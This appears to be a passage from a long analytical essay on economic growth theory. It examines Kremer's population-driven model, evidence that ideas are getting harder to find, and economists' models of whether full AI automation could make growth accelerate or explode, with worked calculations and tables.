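Those odds overstate the evidence, because differences in land area could produce the same ranking even if extra people contributed no extra ideas. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, more metal ores and more varied climates. The five cases are also not fully independent, since Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were once a single landmass. Kremer adds Britain and Japan, which fell behind the nearby mainland after the sea cut them off and caught up when immigrants brought new technology. Without a systematic list of isolated islands, it's hard to know how many others would fit the pattern.

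Kremer also compared population densities, because in a Malthusian economy better technology leads to more people per square kilometre. He set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, then calculated what the model implied for the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
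| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | – |

The density figures don't show whether Australia or Tasmania was more densely populated, because Kremer's range for Tasmania extends both above and below his figure for Australia. He argued that over half of Australia is desert, but excluding half its land only raises its density to about 0.05, which is still within Tasmania's range. Estimates of Tasmania's population before European contact in *Palawa Populations* (2024), a study of the island's Aboriginal people, range from 2,000–3,000 to 20,000. At 20,000 people, Tasmania would have been about eleven times as densely populated as Australia and not far below the Americas.

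The ranking of the larger regions is more reliable, but their densities aren't independent evidence of their technology. Kremer took most of the figures from McEvedy and Jones, who often estimated a region's population from how advanced its farming was.

Kremer's model predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. To match the Old World, Kremer needed a value of c/k more than six times his estimate from world population data. With that value, the Old World's population would have been growing at about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite about seventy years later. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the century after 1500. The model also gives the Americas only a sixth of their recorded density. Kremer raised that figure to about 0.2 by starting with a world population of 10 million instead of 4 million and treating sub-Saharan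 Africa as a separate region. He acknowledged that the calculation required strong assumptions and was sensitive to its starting values.

Tasmania may illustrate a different effect of small populations. According to Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, its people were isolated for 10,000 years, longer than any other people known in human history. During that time they lost the ability to make bone tools. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to explain such losses. According to Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes*, he concluded that the island's population had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. If he's right, population size matters for keeping ideas as well as for having them. But we can't infer much from a population of a few thousand about whether growth from 100 million to 200 million speeds up invention.

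Even if the regions' technology ranked exactly in order of population, that would not show that growth accelerates. If ideas became so much harder to find that progress slowed everywhere, the larger of two regions with the same technology would still have more people looking for ideas, so it would still pull ahead. The isolated regions modestly support the claim that more people have more ideas, but they can't show whether the flow of ideas rises fast enough to speed up growth.

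### How much harder ideas get

The idea-production equation extends Kremer's model to allow for this difficulty:

growth rate of A = c × S^ψ / A^β

S is research effort. Kremer took this to be the whole population, while modern studies measure it from research spending. The exponent ψ describes how the output of ideas changes when more people do research. If ψ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work and above 1 if they help each other. The exponent β, which is separate from the scale exponent B, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. Kremer's simple model sets β at 0. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that each researcher produces.

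In a Malthusian economy, A rises in proportion to p^k. Substituting this into the equation gives

B = ψ − k × β

so growth accelerates only if ψ is greater than k × β.

Fitting a curve to population data gives an estimate of B but cannot separate ψ from β. Kremer considered the extreme possibility that population has no effect and technology speeds up its own growth. If k is one-third, this gives a B of 1 when β is −3. Each doubling of technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

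Kremer ruled out any negative β on similar grounds. He concluded that if B is about 1, ψ must be about 1 or more, so ideas must increase at least in proportion to population. Roodman's B of 0.55 would require a ψ of only 0.55 or more. The argument also assumes β has been constant. Kremer admitted β could have been strongly negative until recently, but he found that implausible because systematic science should make one discovery more likely to lead to another.

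*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity directly, by dividing growth in technology by the research effort behind it. For the US economy, it measured technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. It measured effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for.

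In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth had fallen by a little under half. Research productivity had therefore fallen 41-fold. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

They then checked whether research productivity had also fallen within particular industries and firms. It might not have if the extra researchers were spreading out over a growing number of products, since the effort going into each product could then stay constant while the national total rose. They found declines nearly everywhere, although one of their two measures for cotton improved.

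| Case | Period | Change in research productivity (% a year) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −9.9 and −6.2 | 7.2 and 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, two measures | 1969–2009 | −3.4 and +1.3 | 2.5 and −0.9 |
| Sales of listed US firms | Three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |

They calculated β by assuming that ψ is 1 and dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth in technology. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, so β is 0.2. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because firms greatly increased the number of researchers. Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the low β for chips isn't directly comparable with the 3.4 for the whole economy,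 because doubling chip density is a much smaller economic advance than doubling TFP.

The estimate for the whole economy has several weaknesses. TFP can grow because workers move to better firms, without any new ideas. The US figures leave out foreign research that American firms use, and companies may do some research only to defend their market position. Official spending figures miss informal tinkering, which was probably a larger part of invention in the 1930s than it is now, so they may exaggerate the rise in effort. These problems make the exact value of β uncertain, but they would have to be enormous to account for a 41-fold fall.

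### Faster growth from harder ideas

Roodman points out that the fall in research productivity found by Bloom and his colleagues doesn't rule out accelerating growth. Growth can speed up if research effort rises faster than research productivity falls, and in a Malthusian economy better technology raises research effort by supporting more people.

Suppose the population of such an economy doubles, with k at one-third and ψ at 1. Supporting twice as many people at the same income requires technology to be 2^(1/3) times as good, an improvement of 26%. If β is 1.5, that improvement divides research productivity by 1.26^1.5, or 1.41, which is a fall of 29%. But because there are twice as many people, technology grows 2/1.41, or 1.41, times as fast as before, an increase of 41%.

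If β is 3.4, as in the modern US economy, the same 26% improvement divides research productivity by 2.19. Doubling the number of people no longer makes up for this, so growth slows by 9%. The two effects cancel when β is 3.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data, and that the answer depends on the method of estimation. Kremer also used modern data, and his values of 0.6 for β and 1.2 for ψ are well within the range that produces accelerating growth. But he assumed that research effort grows only as fast as population, at 1% a year, while technology grows at 2%. Bloom and his colleagues found that US research effort had grown at 4.3% a year and technology at about 1.5%. With effort growing much faster and technology more slowly than Kremer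 assumed, the estimate of β has to be much higher.

Land's share of output also matters. When Kremer added machines and buildings to the model, he used a land share of 0.1 as an example. With that share, doubling the population requires technology to improve by only 7%, and growth speeds up by 58% even with β at 3.4. At that value of β, growth accelerates only if land's share is below 0.29. Kremer's one-third is close to that threshold, and nobody knows the land share of ancient economies precisely enough to say whether it was above or below 0.29.

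It's also doubtful that a β measured in a modern economy with research laboratories applies to medieval farmers. Ideas don't always get steadily harder to find. In two areas of cancer research, productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Kremer suggests that farming in the Americas and the Industrial Revolution may each have involved related inventions that made one another easier to find. The modern estimate therefore can't show that growth failed to accelerate in the past, but it does show that growth won't necessarily accelerate just because more people have more ideas.

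The equation also applies to the modern economy, where higher output no longer leads to more people. With ψ at 1, it predicts that technology's growth rate will settle at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. If research effort grew more slowly, technology eventually would too. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth in the years before they wrote.

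### England before and after 1600

English data can help test whether technology grew faster as populations grew. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because they rose when plagues reduced the population. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) accounted for this effect in estimating English productivity from 1250 to 1870. They found no productivity growth before 1600.

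The table compares their estimates with what Kremer's model implies for the whole world. The last column applies his regression slope of 0.52 percentage points per billion people to his population figures, then multiplies the resulting population growth by k, here a third, to get technology growth.

| Period | Productivity growth in England (% a decade) | Growth implied by Kremer's model (% a decade) |
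|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1600–1800 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1810–1860 | 5 | 1.9 |

Growth rises in both columns, as the theory requires, but the English rise is much sharper. At 0.7% a decade, productivity would have increased by about a quarter between 1250 and 1600. Instead it didn't grow, and when growth did start, world population was only about 50% larger than in 1300. This looks more like a step than a gradual response to population. Evidence from one country isn't conclusive, though. Technology may have improved elsewhere before 1600 without reaching England, and England later became a frontier economy, which should have grown faster than the world average.

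The order of events is ambiguous too. In Kremer's figures, Europe's population rose from 60 million in 1400 to 100 million in 1600, just before English productivity began to grow. But productivity did not grow after an earlier rise, to 79 million by 1300. It did grow during the seventeenth century, although Wrigley and Schofield's figures show England's population shrinking slightly in the second half. The Black Death might have provided a cleaner test, because it killed about a third of Europe's people for reasons unrelated to technology. If fewer people have fewer ideas, productivity growth should have slowed afterwards, but English productivity was not growing before the plague.

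Bouscasse and colleagues also found that population growth pushed wages down only weakly, so wages could stay away from subsistence for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution. This contradicts Kremer's simple model, in which population adjusts instantly, but better fits his fuller version, in which population takes time to respond. In that version, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and incomes rise until families choose to have fewer children. Falling birth rates therefore follow from the fuller model without being added as an exception. But Kremer published it 25 years after world population growth had peaked, so he can't claim to have predicted the peak.

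Output growth accelerated partly for reasons other than new ideas. In England, much of the increase during the Industrial Revolution came from work moving from farms to factories, where the fixed supply of land held output back less. In Kremer's model, land's declining importance in production is a fall in k, which raises B even if people have ideas no faster than before. Garfinkel, drawing on what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, concluded that the model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth in earlier centuries too. Kremer suggested that settling new land may have added to population growth in early history. Growth from these sources is no precedent for what artificial researchers might do, even where the historical acceleration was real.

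## Modelling how AI could restart acceleration

In Kremer's model, growth sped up because extra output led to extra people. Models of AI replace those people with machines. They can show whether the premises of the growth-explosion argument imply its conclusion and which premise affects the result most, but not whether the premises are true, because no economy has ever automated all its work.

### The condition for acceleration

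Most of these models start from a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes from its inputs:

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. The exponent a is capital's share of income, about 0.3 in a modern economy. The exponents of K and L add up to 1, so doubling both doubles output.

Today, firms can turn output into more capital but not into more workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which raise output only until every worker has one. If AI could do any job, firms could buy labour as they now buy laptops, and could use extra output to increase every physical input.

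The remaining input is technology, which follows the idea-production equation:

growth rate of A = c × S^ψ / A^β

Suppose that output, capital and research effort S all grow at the same steady rate g. Technology can then grow steadily only at g × ψ/β, because at any faster rate ideas would become harder to find more quickly than research effort could make up for. If r is the combined exponent of the physical inputs that extra output can build, output grows at

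g × (r + ψ/β)

This equals g only if r + ψ/β is exactly 1. If the sum is above 1, output grows faster than its inputs, the extra output buys more inputs, and growth accelerates. If the sum is below 1, growth slows toward zero unless something else, such as a rising number of researchers, sustains it.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition. They use 0.32 for ψ/β, from the published version of Bloom and colleagues' study. This corresponds to a β of about 3.1 if ψ is 1. The table applies that figure to four economies.

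| Economy | What extra output can build | r | r + 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian, land's share one-third | People and tools | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Malthusian, land's share one-tenth | People and tools | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Modern | Machines and buildings | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Fully automated | Machines, buildings and AI workers | 1.00 | 1.32 |

The modern economy falls well short of 1, while a fully automated economy easily exceeds it. Even if some inputs stayed fixed, growth would accelerate as long as r was above 0.68. The conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that money can buy labour, which raises r from 0.3 to 1.

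### One explanation for two periods

Davidson uses the same condition to explain both the acceleration before about 1880 and the steady growth since. In his account, r fell when extra output stopped producing extra people. Because population growth is now slowing, the models he prefers predict that without advanced AI, income growth will slow this century.

Davidson relies partly on two models that cover both periods. In a 2001 model by Charles Jones, families have fewer children once they become rich enough. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, they do so once technology advances quickly enough. Both models also add a change around the Industrial Revolution that speeds up technical progress. In Jones's model, a larger share of the population starts doing research. The feedback loop between people and ideas therefore doesn't explain the whole history by itself. Economists already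 knew the historical pattern when they designed these models, so matching it is only a modest success.

Sharply diminishing returns to research, rather than falling birth rates, might have ended the acceleration. Davidson checked this by modelling each change separately in several growth models. He found that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even with the diminishing returns economists have measured, and that falling birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if diminishing returns had been much milder.

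The condition above supports his second finding. If r is 0.3, growth accelerates only when ψ/β is above 0.7. With ψ at 1, β would have to be below about 1.4, which is less than half the measured value. His first finding depends on land having become a small part of the economy, because the sum is slightly below 1 when land's share is one-third.

Steady growth may have another cause. In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, research would speed up without limit if new firms didn't keep entering and spreading the research effort more thinly. This competition keeps growth steady without requiring any parameter to have an exact value. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, whereas many industries have become more concentrated. But he accepts that some pressure of this kind may exist. If it does, the end of population feedback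 isn't the only reason growth has been steady, and restoring that feedback might not be enough to make growth accelerate.

Davidson still expects growth to accelerate again if AI can do every human job. He concludes that growth would become explosive only if AI greatly sped up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technologies into use.

### How fast an AI workforce could grow

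An economy can meet the condition for acceleration and still take a long time to explode. In the fully automated economy, with ψ at 1, growth eventually becomes hyperbolic with a scale exponent B of 0.32/1.32, or 0.24, less than half of Roodman's estimate for the historical data. Starting from 3%, growth with that exponent would take about 125 years to reach 30%. For growth to explode this century, automation would have to raise it quickly in some other way.

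The second of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments supplies one. They assume no technical progress at all and ask how fast an economy could grow by building AI workers and the capital they use. Growth then depends on two numbers: the share of output that the economy invests, s, and the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, c. They find that growth exceeds 30% a year if c is below $150,000 × s^(10/7). Rearranging this gives

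growth rate = 30% × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c from computing costs. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. They calculate that matching this would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 hardware prices. Growth would then reach 30% if the economy invested 20% of its output, an ordinary rate for a Western country. The table shows growth at other costs.

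| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if 20% of output is invested | Growth if 40% is invested |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% |
| $115,000 | 7% | 14% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |

The $150,000 cost is based on a higher estimate of the brain's computation, 10^16 operations a second, which Carlsmith also considered plausible. The $115,000 row adds a robot to the $15,000 computer. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of their calculation but mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. A workforce that does physical jobs would cost much more than one that only thinks, even though not every worker would need a robot and mass production would make robots cheaper.

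The table also leaves out wear and replacement. If AI systems and machines lost 30% of their value each year, growth in every cell would be 30 percentage points lower. At $15,000 per worker, investing 20% of output would then produce no growth. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the economy would have to invest 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, to grow at 30%.

Falling prices would help. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, which would cut the cost from $150,000 to $15,000 in about eight years. The result therefore depends heavily on when full automation arrives and what it costs.

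Adding AI workers also differs from adding people. If the population and output both double, each person consumes as much as before, but if the AI workforce doubles while the number of people stays the same, the same consumers have to value the extra output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest people in their own country would raise output many times over, even without new technology.

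They call their argument from increasing returns relatively strong, but say they do not strongly endorse the conclusions of this one because of its simplifications.

### When some tasks stay with people

In the models described so far, AI replaces labour completely. A 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, discussed by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, considers what happens when AI replaces labour one task at a time. In its model, output requires many different tasks, and machines take over more of them as technology improves. The remaining tasks can hold back the whole economy, because making more of everything else doesn't replace them. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still expensive. This is called a Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

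Automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only for a while. To maintain faster growth, an economy has to keep automating a constant fraction of the tasks that remain. If even one essential task can't be automated or avoided, it limits growth even when machines do all the others. But if every task is automated, including research, output can become infinite in finite time.

The temporary boost may still be very large. Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument uses a model in which people do a fraction f of tasks and machines do the rest at almost no cost. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one task replaces another. When σ is below 1, automation multiplies output by

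(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

If people do a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Machines alone would raise it tenfold, with the number of people on each remaining task unchanged. Moving everyone else to the remaining tasks gives each one ten times as many workers, which raises output tenfold again. The model assumes that workers can switch tasks without difficulty, for example from accounting to nursing.

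If people still did half the tasks, output would rise only fourfold. Speed also matters, because a 100-fold rise would mean growth of about 30% a year if spread over 18 years, but less than 10% a year if spread over 50.

The formula also shows how fast output would grow at a constant rate of automation. With σ at 0.5, output would grow by 3% a year if machines took over half of the remaining tasks every 47 years. For growth of 30% a year, they would have to take over half of the remaining tasks every five years.

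Treating automated work as almost free exaggerates these effects. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. They also have no good evidence for what fraction of tasks would remain, and they consider this argument the least robust of the three.

### Nordhaus's elasticity condition

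Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, divides the economy into information and everything else. By his estimate, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Whether cheaper computation can transform growth depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials.

This replacement could happen in what people buy or in how firms produce things. Suppose an economy makes only information and handicrafts, and information gets cheaper every year. If consumers readily switch to the cheaper product, they eventually spend nearly all their money on information, and total growth approaches the growth rate of the information sector. If they don't switch readily, they eventually spend nearly all their money on handicrafts, and total growth approaches the slower rate of that sector. Either way, total growth can't exceed that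 of the faster sector.

Substitution in production can have a stronger effect, because information capital helps produce the output that is invested in more information capital. Nordhaus therefore concludes that only substitution in production can make growth rise without limit. This happens if the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs is above 1. Below 1, improvements in information technology eventually stop mattering.

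A small simulation shows how much depends on this number. The economy has a fixed number of workers and a stock of machines, M, which starts at 1. Machines initially earn 30% of income. A constant share of output goes into new machines, whose price halves every five years. Nothing wears out, and the workers themselves never become more productive. With output also starting at 1, the equations are

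output = (0.3 × M^ρ + 0.7)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

increase in M per year = 0.1 × output × 2^(t/5)

where t is the number of years since the start. At σ = 1, the first equation becomes output = M^0.3. Growth starts at 3% in every case.

| Year | Output, σ = 2 | Growth, σ = 2 | Output, σ = 1 | Growth, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 | 3% | 1 | 3% |
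| 10 | 1.7 | 8% | 1.5 | 4.8% | 1.27 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.1 | 20% | 2.5 | 5.6% | 1.39 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 23 | 34% | 3.3 | 5.8% | 1.41 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 220 | 60% | 4.5 | 5.9% | 1.42 | 0.1% |

With an elasticity of 2, growth passes 30% in year 24. With an elasticity of 0.5, the economy has 64 times as many machines after 30 years but only 42% more output. Even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only 43%, because there would be too few people to do the work that machines can't do. By year 20, the machines' share of income has risen from 30% to 72% in the first case and fallen to 3% in the second.

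An elasticity above 1 isn't enough by itself to accelerate growth. If the price of machines stayed constant, growth with an elasticity of 2 would slow from 3% towards 0.9%. Machines also have to keep getting cheaper or better, or start out productive enough that their output can fund a rapid increase in their number.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of the US economy that estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Such values rule out an explosion under Nordhaus's condition. But they come from an economy in which people were still needed for most tasks. Automation could raise the elasticity, for example if machines that only assist drivers give way to machines that can replace them completely.

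Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, show how this can happen. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other. Doing a task produces data that improve the machines for that task, and machines take over once they can do it more cheaply than people. Capital and labour may look like poor substitutes throughout the transition, since the economy still needs the tasks that people do. As machines take over the remaining tasks, output comes to depend on machines alone.

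With a fixed amount of capital, this takes a very long time. The share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40 and again by year 80. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because using machines would be too expensive.

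When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy invest in more capital, output becomes infinite in finite time. This happens even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and capital wears out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run because workers produce the data used to train the machines that replace them. The result depends on data never losing their value and on machines being able to learn every task with enough data. If machines could not learn some task from any amount of data, the limit that Aghion, Jones and Jones described would apply again.

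Measured elasticities therefore matter much more if the list of tasks machines can do stays fixed than if it keeps growing. Nordhaus's condition applies directly to the first case. In the second case, the main questions are whether automation ever reaches the last essential tasks and how quickly.

### Regulation and fixed inputs

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and find none of them decisive. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent it. Governments could limit large training runs, ban AI from courts and hospitals, or restrict the data that developers use. But these rules would have to hold for decades across many countries, while better software and cheaper chips made them easier to evade. They compare regulating AI to controlling nuclear weapons, which some countries acquired despite arms control, rather than to regulating nuclear power, which was held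 back more successfully. They expect the economic and military gains from AI to be too large for governments to forgo.

Their historical example is Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the ban between the 1780s and the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed it. The comparison is loose, because Britain wanted the machines used at home. The ban is better evidence about keeping a technology from rivals than about a country's willingness to limit its own use.

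Davidson adds that one permissive country might be enough. If a country with 1% of world output grew at 30% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, its output would match the rest of the world's in about 20 years. This assumes that the country could obtain the chips, energy and materials it needed without cooperation from other countries.

Land, energy and raw materials raise a different problem, because an economy can't always produce more of them on demand. As a rough test, the condition derived earlier implies that with ψ/β at 0.32, growth still accelerates if such fixed inputs account for less than 32% of production. But this assumes their share stays constant. If they are hard to replace, they become more expensive as everything else becomes abundant, and their share rises until they limit growth.

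Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist, but object that critics rarely work out how much growth the limits would allow. A limit that stops the economy after it has grown a thousandfold would come too late to prevent an explosion. They similarly argue that critics who expect people to prefer goods and services made by humans often fail to take seriously an AI that can do the full range of human work.

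Poor returns to research are less of an obstacle once automation is complete. When r is 1, any positive value of ψ/β produces acceleration, although a small value makes the acceleration very slow. If AI workers are cheap enough, growth could pass 30% without any research. Erdil and Besiroglu are uncertain about how strictly governments will regulate AI, how quickly hard-to-produce inputs can increase, how valuable superhuman abilities would be, and how fast automation will happen.

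### Models of the transition

Newer models are designed to trace the path from today's economy to full automation. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model of AI development with one of economic growth. In the model, investment buys more computing power, which makes AI more capable and lets it do more tasks. The resulting output funds further investment. The model includes the costs of expanding investment quickly, and users can change its assumptions in an online version.

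Epoch AI reports that the model suggests very large investment in AI followed by faster growth. In the default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper. A default scenario isn't necessarily a forecast, but 2027 is less than three months away and growth is still about 3%, so the world economy is not on this path. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs and the costs of various models controversial, but he valued the model as a starting point for argument.

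*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines how progress in one kind of research helps another. Better chips, for example, let researchers run more experiments on software, and better software can help them design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth accelerates if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

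Such connections can cause acceleration even if no sector could accelerate alone. Suppose that in each of two sectors, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6% improvement in the same sector. The gains shrink with each round, so neither sector accelerates by itself. If the same 1% also leads to a 0.5% improvement in the other sector, a 1% improvement in both leads to a further 1.1% in each, and the gains grow with each round.

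Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, software research is fully automated but AI does only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if automation advances quickly enough, so the result again depends crucially on the assumed speed of automation. The six years start only once AI can do all software research.

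### Rising growth without infinity

Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive whenever it is superexponential, even if the rate is far below 30%. As Lee's 1988 model showed, superexponential growth need not make output infinite in finite time. In the simulation with an elasticity of 2, the growth rate eventually doubles every five years, as does the number of machines a given sum can buy, but output is finite at every date.

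Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematical difference for AI capability, and the same reasoning applies to output. Suppose the rate at which a quantity y increases depends only on its current size:

dy/dt = f(y)

Growth is superexponential if f(y)/y rises without limit. Each small increase in y takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by f(y). If the sum of these times stays finite as y goes to infinity, then y reaches infinity at a finite date, called the explosion date.

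In the hyperbolic equation, f(y) is proportional to y^(1+B). Each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. But if f(y) is y × log y, the doublings after the first take roughly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the time the first one took. The total then grows without limit, so there is no explosion date.

Ord argues that economists might see this case between exponential and hyperbolic growth as an unlikely exception only if they have already assumed that growth depends on a power of y. Economic models often make that assumption for convenience, and it guarantees that any superexponential growth will have an explosion date.

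As with output, delays can prevent an infinite result. Ord points to the time needed for one round of feedback, in which one generation of AI systems develops the next. An infinite result requires these rounds to become ever shorter, which is difficult because training AI systems, running experiments and building chip factories all take time.

Delays are much less of an obstacle to 30% growth. When Erdil and Besiroglu modelled delays of a few years between investing money and having new AI workers, growth slowed only slightly.

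## What the record of past automation implies

No economy has automated all its work, but machines have been taking over tasks for well over a century. Economists can therefore test some claims about AI against modern statistics instead of estimates of ancient populations.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Charles Jones, whose 2001 growth model Davidson draws on, starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electric light, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years, but none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Jones adds, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that many of them also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments. People now have 100 million times as many transistors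 on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones suggests in his lecture slides that the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be just the next one. This would fit the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The record is good evidence that a technology can transform daily life without raising the growth rate, but weaker evidence about AI that could do nearly all tasks, because each earlier technology automated only some.

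### Growth accounting by task

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They treat output as the result of many necessary tasks. Either machines or people can do a given task, and each gets better at it at its own pace. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

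A firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. This gives their main equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from other sources, such as better products. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people do.

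For the American private business sector from 1950 to 2023, the calculation goes like this:

1. Official statistics put TFP growth at 1.2% a year and capital's share of income at 0.35. Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.
2. Part of that 2.3% comes from workers crowding into fewer tasks as machines take over the others. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points.
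3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves baseline growth of about −0.1% a year.
4. The machines' lead therefore has to account for about 1.3 points of TFP growth. It applies to only 35% of costs, so the lead itself must be 1.3/0.35, or 3.7 points a year. Jones and Tonetti report 3.6, and the small gap probably comes from rounding.

Baseline growth near zero is more plausible than it sounds, because the official figures already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

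The task model also explains why the productivity of American capital, calculated in the standard way, fell by 1% a year over the period although machines obviously improved. In the model, automation spreads the available machines over more tasks, so each task has less capital. Measured productivity can therefore fall while every machine gets better.

### How much growth came from automation

Switching a task to machines produces no gain at the moment of the switch, so one defensible answer is that automation contributed nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti prefer to ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after some starting year. Machines would then do the same old tasks ever more cheaply, and those tasks would make up a shrinking share of firms' costs, so further improvements in the machines would hardly matter.

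| Sector | Period | Human tasks automated (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) | Machines' lead (points a year) | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987–2017 | 4.2 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
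| Retail | 1987–2017 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987–2017 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde (2026) attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. That matches the figures for three of the industries. The figure for the whole private business sector is much higher, mainly because the hypothetical freeze starts in 1950, so the losses build up over 73 years.

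The last two columns are minimum estimates if the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour as the average remaining human task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, people are slow at long calculations, so calculation absorbs a lot of labour until a machine takes it over. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured whether it holds. If machines have mostly taken over tasks that used little labour, automation contributed less than the table suggests.

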